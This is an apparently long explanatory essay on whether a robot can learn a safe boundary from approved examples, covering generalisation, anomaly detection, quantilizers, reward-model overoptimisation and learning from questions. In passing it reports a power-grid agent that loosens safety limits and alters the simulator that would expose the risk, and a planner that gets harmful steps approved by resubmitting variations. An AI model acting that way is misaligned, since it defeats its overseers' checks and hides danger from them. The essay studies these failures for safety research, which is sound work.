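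Models that saw only the final output during training scored 0% on new sequences, even those of just two operations. Models that also learned to write out the result of each operation were nearly perfect. Both kinds of model had learned all the operations, so the difference came from whether the training data showed the intermediate states.

Some earlier studies found that final-output models could generalise. Pruthi and colleagues trace much of this success to new sequences that do the same thing overall as a training sequence. For instance, sorting the letters and then picking the most frequent one gives the same result as picking it without sorting. In tests with such operations, final-output models got 4% of new sequences right when none were equivalent to a training sequence, and 70% when all were.

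Llama 3 8B, a much larger language model, showed a similar pattern when it predicted the output of computer programs. Extra training helped substantially if it included other programs with the same function, and only slightly if it didn't. Real programs differ in many ways at once, and Pruthi and colleagues don't claim that shared functions explain the whole gap.

This is a reason to record the kitchen's state after every step, as safe action model learning does. A network trained only on whole plans and the cook's final approval has a harder task. Step-by-step training also has limits, since both kinds of model did worse when operations appeared in positions, or next to other operations, that had been rare in training.

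Records of a skilled cook have another weakness. A world model is a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. *AnyGoal* (2026) points out that if an expert always takes the same action in a given state, a model can predict every recorded step while ignoring the action. For example, if the cook always washes a dirty board, the network may learn that dirty boards become clean, and predict a clean board even when the robot slices salad on a dirty one. *AnyGoal* proves that if actions make a difference, a model that ignores them must be wrong about some new pairings of familiar states and actions. Safe action model learning would not permit slicing on a dirty board, because no run shows it. The trained network still makes a prediction, and a planner may rely on it.

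In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), a simulated robot learned commands made of a verb, an adjective and a noun, training on a third of the possible commands. It succeeded at 85.1% of the untrained commands when there were 180 possible commands, compared with 29% when there were 48. The share of commands in training was the same, so the larger vocabulary itself seems to have helped. This agrees with the drawing experiments, in which the number of partners for each shape mattered more than the share of the grid.

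Even 85.1% is far from the guarantee that an explicit action model gives, and these commands recombine a fixed set of words. *Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) distinguishes new combinations of features from new sets of objects, such as going from two stacked blocks to three, and notes that there has been relatively little research into how several methods perform on new sets of objects. The survey *World Models* (2026) concludes that researchers often claim compositional generalisation for world models but rarely demonstrate it rigorously.

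### Having a concept without using it

The optimistic claim requires a network to have concepts and also to use them in new combinations. In some experiments, Redhardt and colleagues gave networks an explicit list of the modules in each task, but the networks that failed to generalise had lost part of this information by their deeper layers.

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) finds consistent evidence that networks store information in separable parts. One explanation it offers for why they still handle new combinations poorly is that they develop such separable representations only for combinations they have met. The paper compares this to a dictionary of word vectors, which can have a very regular structure but no entry for a word that was not in the training data. It leaves open whether larger networks fail for this reason.

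If they do, finding a neat "poison" feature inside a network would be weak evidence that it responds correctly to poison in an unfamiliar dish, and someone would have to test it on such dishes.

### Unusual inputs and long lists of features

A few approved meals might also be enough if the robot only had to notice when a new meal is abnormal in some way. A pretrained network would turn each meal into a list of features, and the robot would refuse meals whose features are too different from those of approved meals. A richer list seems like an obvious improvement, because each added feature is another chance to notice a problem.

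Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen argue in *No Free Lunch* (2023) that adding more attributes makes a detector worse at noticing anomalies in each one. In a simplified model with d normally distributed attributes, the detector's sensitivity (the share of anomalies it catches minus the share of normal cases it flags) falls in proportion to 1/√d.

A follow-up paper, *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection* (2023), examines whether larger pretrained models would solve this. Its example is a hypothetical perfect model that can describe photographs of birds by any attributes a designer requests. The designer should request as few attributes as possible but has to include the one that will turn out to be abnormal, which nobody knows in advance. The paper concludes that no single set of features suits every detection task.

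How the robot combines its features also matters. Suppose d independent features each follow a normal distribution, and a dangerous meal is five standard deviations from the average in just one of them. One robot adds up the squared deviations of all the features, and another checks each feature separately. Both set their thresholds to refuse 5% of ordinary meals.

| Features | Dangerous meals caught by adding deviations | Dangerous meals caught by separate checks |
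|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96% | 99% |
| 100 | 50% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 14% | 84% |

If the robot adds up all 1,000 features, ordinary variation in 999 of them hides the one that matters. Checking each feature separately mostly avoids this problem, but only if the danger appears mainly in one feature. A network may instead represent "poison" weakly across hundreds of features that also respond to colour and texture.

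The table assumes that the robot already knows the normal range of every feature, but learning those ranges takes examples. Suppose the robot accepts a meal only if every feature lies between the lowest and highest values among the approved meals. To bring false refusals down to 10%, it needs about 190 approved meals if there are 10 independent features, and about 19,000 if there are 1,000. The number of examples therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of features rather than exponentially, but a few approved meals are enough only if something has already narrowed the features to the few that matter.

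### When several structures fit the examples

A network can learn a regular rule that isn't the one its trainers wanted. Taylor and colleagues retell a classic parable about a network trained to distinguish American tanks from Soviet ones. All the photographs of Soviet tanks came from sunny days and all those of American tanks from cloudy days, so the network learned to recognise brightness. They also relate a story from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory made microscope slides of different types of bugs on different days. The size of the bubbles in the slides changed from day to day, and a classifier used it to identify the bugs very accurately.

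If several rules fit the examples, the learner's design determines which one it learns. Many networks tend to learn simple functions. This may be why Redhardt and colleagues' networks found the general solution when there were too many tasks to memorise easily. The same tendency favours classifying by brightness over classifying by the shape of a gun turret, and the rule "looks like a burrito" over "looks like a burrito and contains no poison".

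Sethi and colleagues show how much chance can affect whether a network finds the structure. They trained ten networks, differing only in their random starting point, to draw an arrow at a requested angle between 45° and 315°. All ten drew those angles correctly, so they were indistinguishable on the training data. Outside that range, four had an average error below 2°, three were off by 8° to 15°, and three had errors above 30° near 0°.

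The architecture also affects the choice. When Sethi and colleagues replaced their network with a different type of about the same size, accuracy outside the training range fell from 68% to 11% for angles but rose from 53% to 80% for the number of objects. Both types were almost perfect on what they had trained on.

Small changes in training can have similar effects. In *Complexity Induction* (2026), a network learned to name 10 combinations of colour and shape but, unsurprisingly, never recognised the two that were missing. Each combination had its own label, and training gave the network no reason to use the two spare labels. After training with a different mixture of labels, it recognised red circles an average of 71% of the time and yellow triangles 57% of the time over 80 runs. Individual runs ranged from below 10% to above 90%, depending on the random starting point.

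*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) re-examines a network that learned to interpret phrases in small invented languages. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, who created the network, had reported that it was perfectly systematic, meaning it could use any familiar word in any suitable place. The paper found that the network failed in several ways, and that slight changes to the training data produced networks that were plainly not systematic.

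Taylor and colleagues suggest defining a conservative concept as the set of instances that are unambiguously positive. A robot could approximate this by training several networks and accepting only what all of them accept. Ten networks that disagree as much as the arrow-drawing ones would reveal the ambiguity. But networks with the same design and data can all make the same mistake, such as ignoring ricin. The closure avoids this problem if the right rule is in the hypothesis class, because it accepts only what every rule that fits the data accepts, not just the ten that training happened to find.

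### Facts without a pattern

Some facts have no structure for a network to find. Suppose a kitchen uses wild mushrooms, and colour, shape and smell don't predict which species are toxic. Knowing which of 500 species are toxic then gives the robot no information about the next one.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, study facts of this kind, which they call arbitrary because the rest of the training data doesn't determine whether they are true. They prove that a calibrated language model, roughly one whose probabilities for statements match how often such statements occur, must sometimes produce false statements about arbitrary facts. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) summarises the result as follows: the rate of false statements is at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, less any miscalibration.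 *Innovation* (2026) describes a version with further assumptions, in which a calibrated model's rate roughly equals the total probability of facts absent from its training data.

The number of facts that appear exactly once helps to estimate how many are missing. For example, if 200 of the 1,000 approved mushroom dishes in the robot's records use a species that appears in no other dish, about 20% of future dishes will probably use a species the robot has never seen. Kalai and colleagues use the same idea in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) and trace it to an estimate by Alan Turing.

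A conservative robot refuses those dishes. Its ignorance leads to false refusals, whereas a language model that always answers makes false statements. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* tests an intermediate approach, deliberately miscalibrating a model so that it assigns more probability to facts it has learned well. This reduces hallucination. Like a conservative boundary, the change keeps the model closer to its data.

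Facts without a pattern don't by themselves require exponentially many examples. If all the safe species are equally common, learning twice as many species takes about twice as many examples. The number grows exponentially only if combinations of facts also have no pattern, so that each of the billion possible states of 30 facts could be safe or unsafe independently of the others. Many dangerous combinations do follow a pattern. Bleach releases chlorine gas when mixed with acids in general, so a single rule covers vinegar, lemon juice and acidic descaler.

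Broad training can also teach a network patternless facts directly, for example from a mushroom guide. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, large language models seldom make mistakes about facts that come up often, such as Einstein's birthday. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for errors about facts that tend to appear more than once, or about systematic facts such as arithmetic. A well-known poisonous mushroom is therefore a much smaller problem than one that only a single obscure source describes.

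A network starts training without information about which facts follow a pattern, and it can learn a false pattern from approved examples. After fifty approved dishes with white mushrooms, it may well learn that white mushrooms are safe, but the deadly destroying angel is also white and looks much like an edible mushroom.

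## Searching for the best plan inside the boundary

A robot that has wrongly learned that white mushrooms are safe will poison few people while the cook does the shopping, because shops hardly ever sell destroying angels. The same boundary, with the same error rate on ordinary meals, becomes more dangerous if the robot plans its own meals and prefers cheap ingredients. Destroying angels grow wild and cost nothing, so they may turn up in the plans that score best.

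### One harmful plan among many proposals

Suppose a planner proposes plans at random, the boundary checks each one, and a fraction f of the proposals is both harmful and accepted. The chance that n proposals contain at least one such plan is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If f is 0.0001, this is about 10% for 1,000 proposals and 99.995% for 100,000.

Whether the planner picks a harmful plan depends on its objective. Suppose the boundary accepts 10,000 of the 100,000 proposals, and about 10 of the accepted plans are harmful. A planner that picks an accepted plan at random picks a harmful one 0.1% of the time. But if the harmful plans score highest, perhaps because they skip a slow safety step, a planner that picks by score chooses one almost every time. Edge instantiation makes harmful plans more likely to score highest than they would be by chance.

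To keep the chance of a harmful plan at 1% over 100,000 proposals, (1 − f)^100,000 has to be 0.99, so f has to be about one in ten million. The formula ln(N/δ)/ε gives the number of labelled examples that guarantees this. For conjunctions over 30 facts and 95% confidence, it is

(ln 3³⁰ + ln 20)/10⁻⁷ = (32.96 + 3.00)/10⁻⁷ ≈ 360 million.

A kitchen that labels 100 meals a day would need almost 10,000 years. The formula gives an upper limit, but for the hardest distributions any learner needs a number of examples roughly proportional to 1/ε.

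This number grows with the amount of search, at about 3,600 labelled examples for each proposal. It isn't exponential in the number of facts, since 60 facts would only about double it. But it can grow exponentially with plan length, because longer plans allow exponentially more proposals. A planner that considers all 430 million eight-step plans in the kitchen would need about 1.5 trillion examples by the same formula. An error rate is no longer a useful target at that scale, because even one harmful plan among the 430 million is too many.

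The labelled examples also have to come from the same source as the proposals. A planner's proposals change as it gets better at searching, so earlier examples may no longer match them.

A learner that is corrected after every verdict, like the verifier in *Verify to Amplify*, doesn't need this assumption. If it follows the majority of the conjunctions that still fit, it makes at most 47 mistakes over 30 facts. But *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning*, an essay on teaching concepts to AI systems, points out that such a limit doesn't determine when the mistakes happen, and one of them could fall on a pivotal decision. A limit of 47 is acceptable for a spam filter but not for a kitchen, where any mistake could poison a guest.

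### When search does no harm

The closure avoids this problem if the cook's rule is in the hypothesis class. It then contains no false acceptances, so f is zero, and a planner can search a billion plans without finding a harmful one that the boundary accepts.

For conjunctions over 30 facts, 360 approved meals are enough to keep false refusals at 10%. The ordinary learner needs a million times as many examples for the same class because it uses them to limit false acceptances, which the planner seeks out. If the closure refuses the best safe plan, the planner uses the next best one, which makes dinner slightly worse.

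The danger returns if the list is missing a single fact. Suppose the robot's list includes whether the rice is hot when served, but not how long it stood in the kitchen beforehand. Bacteria in cooked rice can produce a toxin that survives reheating. The cook forgets to put the rice away about once in 10,000 meals, and a robot that picked accepted plans at random would serve such rice about as often. A robot that minimises cost would leave rice out every night, because reusing it is cheaper than cooking more and the fridge uses electricity. The boundary would accept these meals because every fact on the list has an approved value, so rice that had been left out would be served 10,000 times as often.

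A missing fact does less damage if the listed facts restrict it. If the list includes "rice cooked today" and the cook has approved only meals where this is true, the robot can't serve yesterday's rice, even though nobody told it about the toxin.

Arbital raises the same worry about conservative concepts in general. If safety depends on conservatism, a powerful search will find any loophole in the definition of "conservative", and even a fairly simple and narrow concept may include some dangerous instances. One suggestion there is to refer unusual steps to people. Another is to define a plan as exceptional if it is the only conservative plan with some special property the search was looking for. The puzzle is that every planned event is special in at least one way, namely that the AI planned it.

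A crude version of the second suggestion is to treat the score as one more fact and refuse any plan that scores higher than every approved plan. With 360 approved plans on record, an ordinary new plan has only a 1 in 361 chance of outscoring them all, so the rule causes few false refusals. It would exclude a dinner that costs a tenth as much as the cheapest one the cook has made. But the planner can still aim for a score just below the record, and harmful plans may reach that score too. To stop the planner from seeking out those plans, a designer has to stop it from always taking the best plan it can find.

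### Choosing at random from the best ordinary plans

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed this in her paper *Quantilizers* (2016). MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced it, gives the example of an AI that maximises its stock market winnings without regard for whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer starts with a base distribution over plans, such as those a cook would ordinarily make. It ranks these plans by score and picks one at random from the best fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates the cook, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser.

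The limit on harm takes three steps to derive:

- Let p(a) be the probability that the cook makes plan a, and let h(a) be the harm it does, which is never negative. The cook's expected harm is the sum of p(a) × h(a) over all plans.
- The quantilizer never picks a plan outside the best fraction q, and it picks each plan inside with probability at most p(a)/q.
- Its expected harm is therefore at most the sum of (p(a)/q) × h(a), which is 1/q times the cook's expected harm.

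The limit holds even if nobody knows what h is, so it covers harms the designer never thought of. In the rice example, a quantilizer with q = 1% would serve rice left out overnight at most once in 100 meals. That is still far too often, but the maximiser would serve it every day.

According to *Explained simply quantilizers*, Taylor also proved that no method can do better if the only thing known about the harm is that the base distribution keeps it low on average. The post recommends sampling N ordinary plans and taking the best, which is simpler and almost as good. Each draw has probability p(a) of being plan a, so this method picks any given plan at most N times as often as the cook would, and its limit on harm is N times the ordinary level.

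The table applies this to a robot that filters its plans with a learned boundary. It assumes that scores are normally distributed and that the chance of choosing a harmful plan must not exceed 1%. The last column again uses conjunctions over 30 facts and 95% confidence.

| How the robot chooses | Average score, in standard deviations above an ordinary plan | Largest share of plans that may be harmful and accepted | Labelled examples that suffice |
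|---|---|---|---|
| Any ordinary plan | 0 | 1 in 100 | 3,600 |
| Random plan from the best 10% | 1.8 | 1 in 1,000 | 36,000 |
| Random plan from the best 1% | 2.7 | 1 in 10,000 | 360,000 |
| Random plan from the best 0.1% | 3.4 | 1 in 100,000 | 3.6 million |
| Best of 100,000 plans | 4.4 | 1 in 10 million | 360 million |

Going from the best 0.1% to the best of 100,000 improves the score by one standard deviation and requires a hundred times as many examples. A quantilizer faces the same trade-off as a planner that searches hard. Its advantage is that the designer chooses q, and the limit on harm stays the same even if the planner later becomes much better at searching.

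For some tasks, quantilizing removes nearly all chance of success. If only one ordinary plan in 10¹⁰ would work, as in Steinhardt's example, a quantilizer with q = 1% finds a working plan about once in 100 million attempts.

If the cook already makes harmful plans less than once in 10,000 times, the robot can quantilize at q = 1% without any labels. It could take 1,000 recorded plans and pick one of the best ten at random, but this only repeats old plans. To make new ones, it needs a model of the cook's plans, and any harmful plans the model wrongly includes add to the risk. If the model's total variation error is η, the chance of harm can rise by as much as η/q. Keeping that increase below one percentage point with q = 1% requires an error below 0.0001. The Bayesian network that needed about 24,000 examples for an error of 0.1 would need about 24 billion to reach 0.0001, because dividing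 the error by 1,000 multiplies the number of examples by a million.

Quantilizing seems more useful with a closure than on its own. The closure excludes every harm that the cook's conditions on the listed facts rule out, however hard the planner searches. The quantilizer limits how much more common the remaining harms can become.

### New recipes and repeated choices

*Learning a concept using only positive examples* describes an earlier version of the idea, in which a system has to make burritos in a factory that builds them atom by atom. The system learns the distribution of approved burritos, then samples from it, restricted to burritos the factory can print. If the only printable burritos contained dangerous machines, the system would be certain to print one of them.

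The post measures this danger in bits of unnaturalness. One bit means that some burrito has become up to twice as likely as in the learned distribution, and ten bits mean about a thousand times as likely. A quantilizer with q = 1/1,024 therefore has at most ten bits, and the expected harm rises by at most a factor of 1,024.

Harmless novelty also uses up bits. Any new way of making burritos produces some that the old ways were unlikely to produce, so a system with a strict limit may be unable to make anything. *The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples* describes a case in which a distant gamma-ray burst has raised the level of carbon-14 in the food chain, so every approved burrito is slightly radioactive. Suppose the learned distribution gives burritos with normal radiation a total probability of one in a million, and the robot can now buy only normal ingredients. Making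 any burrito then takes 20 bits, and the limit on harm becomes a million times looser, even though the new burritos are safer than the examples.

Repeated choices can also add up to something very unnatural. If a robot quantilizes each of 20 steps separately and always picks from the better half, it can make a particular 20-step plan about a million times as likely as the cook would. If each step does its harm separately, the total harm still at most doubles, but it can grow far more when the harm comes from a combination of steps, as with bleach and vinegar. Quantilizing the whole plan once makes any plan at most twice as likely as the cook would. For a long series of burritos, the post suggests also limiting how unnatural the design process may be, though it leaves the details open.

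The limit also covers only harm. *When to use quantilization* splits an action's value into an explicit part, which the designer has written down, and an implicit part, which the designer has left out. Taylor's original setting assumes that the implicit part can only lower the value. But an ordinary burrito might change the course of history for better or worse, with large expected harm and an equally large expected benefit. *Learning a concept using only positive examples* points out that if an AI could predict such effects, a single bit of selection would be enough to exclude every burrito with good effects. The expected harm would then at most double, but the benefit that had offset it would be gone.

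### How much information a safe objective needs

The calculations so far give upper limits on the number of examples. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a lower limit on how much information a designer has to give an agent that will search for the best outcome it can reach.

In their simplest case, each outcome is safe with probability s, and the agent turns out to be able to reach it with probability a. Both are independent from one outcome to the next. The designer doesn't know which outcomes will be reachable. The objective therefore has to identify a long list of safe outcomes, about 1/a of them, so that at least one is likely to be available. If the agent is to end up with a safe outcome with probability v, the objective has to contain at least this many bits about the designer's preferences:

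(1/a) × [v log₂(v/s) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − s))].

If s and a are both one in a million and v is 90%, this is about 17.5 million bits. A yes/no approval provides at most one bit, so the designer would need to give at least 17.5 million approvals. Marklund and colleagues expect the real figure to be impractically large for an agent that writes and runs software, since describing a single outcome might take terabytes and the list might contain millions or billions of outcomes.

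This result supports the pessimists' case only if the safety of one outcome gives no information about any other, which is the premise that any set may be the concept. If the cook's rule is a conjunction over 30 facts, 48 bits identify it, whatever the robot can reach. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the theorem to outcomes that fall into known groups, where everything in a group is equally good. They argue that the requirement could remain very large. But the groups are still independent, so the extension also leaves out rules that cover many groups at once, such as "no ricin".

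They also prove a result that favours limited search. However few bits the designer provides, there is an objective and a strength of optimisation with which the agent does better than a safe starting policy, as long as some of the best uninformed policies would turn out better than others. The agent is penalised for moving away from the starting policy, which has a similar effect to quantilizing. The designer still has to find a suitable strength, and too much optimisation can be disastrous. In one of their examples, an agent that runs a power grid has to reduce outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and then changes the simulator that would have revealed the risk.

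### Experiments with learned judges

AI developers often train a judge, called a reward model, to predict which of two responses people would prefer, and then optimise a language model against it. Experiments with reward models show how quickly a search can reach the point where a higher score no longer means a better response. They measure average quality rather than rare disasters, so they can't establish how often a search finds a poisoned meal.

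Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran the classic experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of people to label pairs of responses, and trained smaller judges on the labels. A language model then wrote n responses to each prompt, and the small judge picked the one it scored highest. As n grew, the small judge's score kept rising, while the true score, which came from the large model, rose and then fell.

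The true score followed the formula

d × (α − β × d), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Here α and β depend on the judge. Gao and colleagues found the formula with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. The formula implies that the score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For example, if the score peaked when picking the best of 100 responses, the gain would be gone when picking the best of about 5 million.

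The decline supports the pessimists, since the judges had at first been accurate enough to improve the responses. The effect of training data is more encouraging. Judges of every size were hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, but beyond that, more comparisons gave higher true scores and less decline. Since a response can be hundreds of words long, a few thousand comparisons is far fewer than smooth density estimation would require. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but repeating the same ones four times made no difference. A larger language model also didn't over-optimise more than a small one.

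Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of training data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They trained judges on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again with a large model in place of people, and let each judge pick from up to 8,192 responses to new prompts. They recorded the highest true score each judge reached at any amount of search. The improvement grew roughly in proportion to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons.

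This growth is very slow. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40%, and doubling it requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, from 600 to about 130 billion. For the smallest judges, a law based on log M fit almost as well, but growth in proportion to M or √M fit much worse. The result held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels, and also for larger judges.

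Aouad and colleagues explain the law with a model in which each response's quality is drawn independently from a normal distribution. Their upper limit on the improvement is proportional to √min(K, log(1 + 2pM)), where K measures how far the search moves away from the original language model, p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt, and M is the number of comparisons. When a judge picks the best of n responses, K is about ln n − 1, so the useful number of responses to search is roughly proportional to M. Searching more than that risks over-optimisation, although a smaller search would leave some of the information in the comparisons unused.

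In the table for quantilizers, scores also rise slowly while the number of examples grows in proportion to the search. This supports the pessimists if a task needs an exceptional plan, because each further improvement takes many times more data, but it supports the optimists if a good ordinary plan is enough. The law doesn't depend on the number of variables in a response in either case.

Accuracy on a fixed test can also be a misleading guide to which judge to use. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained some judges of creative writing to give only a verdict and others to reason in writing first. A language model repeatedly wrote pairs of stories and learned from the judge's choices. A larger judge, trained on story rankings from Reddit votes, then rated the results on an Elo scale like the one used in chess.

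The judges that reasoned were more accurate on the fixed test at every size, but the judges that gave only a verdict produced the better writer in seven of eight matched comparisons. In one experiment, training raised a reasoning judge's accuracy from 60% to 83%. The writer that learned from the trained judge reached a rating of 803 and then fell to 501. The writer that learned from the untrained judge peaked lower but ended at 542. Raychev and colleagues cite earlier work, including two papers from 2025, that also found that test accuracy poorly predicts results under optimisation.

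This supports the pessimists, because a designer can't rely on a test with ordinary examples to tell which boundary will withstand a search. However, the two kinds of judge differed in training as well as in whether they reasoned, and a smaller follow-up with a different judge doing the ratings was inconclusive.

When the writer stayed the same size, larger verdict-only judges produced better writers, and this trend continued even after the judges were larger than the writer. This fits Christiano's suggestion that the judge should be somewhat more powerful than the AI it judges, but Raychev and colleagues caution that it doesn't prove that judging a story is harder than writing one.

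## Asking questions, abstaining and generating without the full boundary

A reward model has to score every response it receives, even unfamiliar ones, but a kitchen robot that is unsure about a meal can ask the cook or make something else. How many examples these options save depends on the kind of rule the cook follows.

### What questions can settle

In a membership query, the learner asks whether a particular instance belongs to the concept. Suppose the cook's rule is a conjunction over 30 facts and the robot has a single approved meal. For each fact, the robot describes the same meal with only that fact changed and asks whether it would still be acceptable. The fact is a condition of the rule only if the cook says no. After 30 questions the robot knows the rule exactly. Without questions, it may need about 360 approved meals and still refuse 10% of ordinary ones. The robot only has to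 describe the meals, so it can learn about ricin without anyone making a poisoned dish.

Valiant's 1984 model allowed such questions, and Hanneke and colleagues have now worked out which classes they make learnable. For yes/no facts, a class is learnable exactly when, for any set of approved examples, there is a short series of questions whose answers prove that all the examples are safe, meaning that every rule that fits the answers accepts every example. Each question may depend on the earlier answers. A series is short if its length grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of facts.

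This proof is useful even though the robot already knows that its examples are safe, because the robot can then accept anything allowed by every rule that fits the answers. The resulting boundary covers all the examples, and it has no false acceptances if the cook answers correctly. A short series of questions can produce only a limited number of different boundaries, so one that covers all the examples so far will probably cover most new ordinary meals.

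Hanneke and colleagues give a class that can be learned only by asking questions. In kitchen terms, suppose an oven has 2²⁹ settings, about 537 million, and one unknown setting is dangerous with the fan off. With the fan on, that setting is safe but every lower one is dangerous. If all the approved meals used the oven with the fan off, any other setting might be the dangerous one, so a robot that can't ask questions can only repeat settings it has seen. A robot that can ask questions starts with a setting in the middle with the fan on. Each answer eliminates half of the remaining candidates, so it finds the dangerous setting after 29 questions.

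Questions don't help with the class in which at most one state is unsafe, because each yes, like each approved meal, clears only one state. To accept 90% of 2³⁰ equally common states, the robot still has to see or ask about 966 million of them. Asking about them all at one question per second would take about 31 years.

The robot would find the exception at once with a different kind of question, an equivalence query. It proposes a whole rule, such as "every meal is safe", and the cook either agrees or gives a counterexample. But the cook has to know about the exception and think of it, and a conservative boundary was supposed to spare people from thinking of every poison.

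### Three questions about rice

Weighted scores show how much questions can help when facts are numbers. In the earlier example, rice is safe if a weighted sum of its minutes out of the fridge and the room temperature is below some threshold, and no number of approved meals is enough to learn this if they lie on a circle. With questions, the algorithm of Hanneke and colleagues works like this:

1. Stretch a rubber band around the approved meals in a chart of minutes against degrees.
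2. Pick a corner of the band, extend the two edges that meet there, and add a third line to make a triangle that contains the whole band.
3. Ask the cook about the three corners of the triangle. If all three are safe, accept everything inside, because a straight limit can't cut off part of a triangle without cutting off a corner.
4. If the cook refuses any of them, try another corner of the band.

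The corner of the band nearest the true limit must work, because neither of its edges leads towards the limit, so the extended edges never cross it. The triangle also solves the problem with the circle. It has only three sides, so if it contains a few hundred random meals from the circle, it probably contains most of the other meals there.

With more numbers, the triangle becomes a simplex, which has one more corner than there are numbers. There are too many candidate simplexes to check one by one, so the algorithm uses a search method that works out the cook's verdict on all their corners from far fewer questions. For d numbers, it needs a number of examples proportional to

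(d² log d × log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε

and a number of questions proportional to d³ log³ d × log(1/(εδ)). For 30 numbers, 10% error and 95% confidence, that is about 147,000 examples and 24 million questions, ignoring constant factors. A cook who answered one question a minute without a break would need 46 years. The true requirement may be much smaller, since the lower limit that Hanneke and colleagues prove works out to only four examples or questions. Their algorithm is also too slow to run efficiently when there are many numbers.

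The algorithm doesn't work for yes/no facts, because it has to ask about points between the real states. Weighted scores aren't learnable if the robot can ask only about real states.

### Asking about unusual steps

Arbital suggests that a planner could ask questions without learning the whole boundary. If the plan with the fewest side effects has one unusual step, such as building a burrito with a nanomachine, the planner would flag that step and wait for a person to check it.

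A robot can ask far fewer questions if it asks only about what it plans to do. If at most one state is unsafe, learning 90% of the boundary takes 966 million answers, but a robot that makes one unfamiliar meal a day needs one answer a day. The answers can also extend the boundary, just as new approved meals do.

Yudkowsky expects flagging to have the usual problems of relying on people to check things, including that people are worst at judging cases unlike any they have seen. The theorems about questions assume that every answer is right. A wrong yes about ricin removes the condition on ricin for every meal, and a wrong yes about one corner of a triangle can approve a whole region of unsafe rice. The corners may also be strange cases, such as rice that stood for ten hours in a room at 1 °C, or for minus twenty minutes.

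*Reliable prediction* discusses the same difficulty for a system that predicts people's answers and asks them when it is unsure. If the system picks the most ambiguous questions, it may ask weird ones instead of informative ones. One remedy is to ask only questions drawn from a realistic model of what people ask. This might work for training, but it doesn't suit flagged steps, since the robot flags them because they are unusual.

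A planner can also get a harmful step approved by proposing variations of it repeatedly. Suppose the cook wrongly approves 1% of harmful steps, independently each time, and the planner answers every refusal with a slightly different harmful step. After 69 proposals, the chance that the cook has approved at least one is 50%. A designer could limit this by stopping the planner after a few refusals.

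The cook also needs to know when the robot has had enough teaching. *STAND* presents a method that uses a few lessons, given by people while the system works, to learn when an action is allowed. With little data, it did better than several standard methods, including version spaces, which keep track of every rule that fits the data. It also accurately estimated when its performance on new examples was improving. That could save a teacher many unnecessary lessons, but a method with better average performance can still accept a dangerous action.

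### Answering only when every rule agrees

A robot that can say "I don't know" can save its questions for meals it is unsure about. In 1988, Rivest and Sloan studied learners that must never give a wrong answer but may abstain. Such a learner keeps every rule that fits its examples and answers only when all those rules agree. It accepts the closure, as before, but rejected examples now let it tell meals it knows are unsafe from uncertain ones.

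The earlier robot, with six facts and three approved meals, has three surviving conditions, which are cooked chicken, a washed board and no ricin. Any combination of these may be the cook's rule, so eight rules still fit. They agree on only 8 of the 64 states, all of them safe, and the robot is unsure about the other 56. If the cook then rejects a description that matches an approved meal except for ricin, the four remaining rules all forbid ricin, so the robot knows that 32 states are unsafe and is unsure about only 24. Two more such rejections, one for raw chicken and one for an unwashed board, leave a single rule, and the robot is no longer unsure about any state.

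If the learner has to be sure about nearly everything, meeting this standard takes exponentially many examples, even for boxes and evenly spread inputs. Kivinen showed this in 1990, according to *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020). If a meal is safe only when each of 30 numbers is in the lower half of its range, about one random meal in a billion is safe. Until the learner sees a safe one, it can't be sure that any new meal is unsafe, because a tiny box of safe meals around the new one would fit all the rejections. A robot that starts from approved meals avoids this problem because it can refuse unsafe meals without being sure about them. About 4,300 approved meals are enough for a box.

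Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, adapted the idea to learners whose own actions affect which examples they see. In their KWIK model, inputs arrive one at a time, and the learner must either answer correctly or output "I don't know". The less often it abstains, the better it does. A reader of the Arbital page predicted that machine learning researchers would see conservative concepts as a form of KWIK learning unless someone offered a more concrete proposal.

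A robot that says "I don't know" when unsure can do so for far more unsafe meals than safe ones. Consider again a conjunction over 30 facts and one approved meal. At most 30 doubtful meals can turn out to be safe, because each one removes at least one condition. But suppose all 30 conditions are real and a planner proposes meals that each break a different set of 15, of which there are about 155 million. Each refusal shows only that at least one of those 15 conditions is real, so the robot remains unsure about every set it hasn't tried. Asking about one change at a time would settle the rule in 30 questions, so a robot that only passes on the planner's proposals uses the cook's time badly.

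### New meals from any source

These learners judge each meal without knowing which others they will have to judge. Goldwasser and colleagues cover many more classes by showing the learner a batch of new inputs before it answers. The learner first gets n labelled examples, approved and rejected, from an ordinary source. It then gets n new inputs without labels, which can come from anywhere, even from an adversary who knows the algorithm and the examples.

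The algorithm first fits a rule to the labelled examples. It then looks for a second rule in the class that agrees with the first on every labelled example but disagrees with it on many of the new inputs. It abstains on the inputs where the two disagree. It repeats this with other rules until none disagrees with the first on more than a fraction ε of the new inputs.

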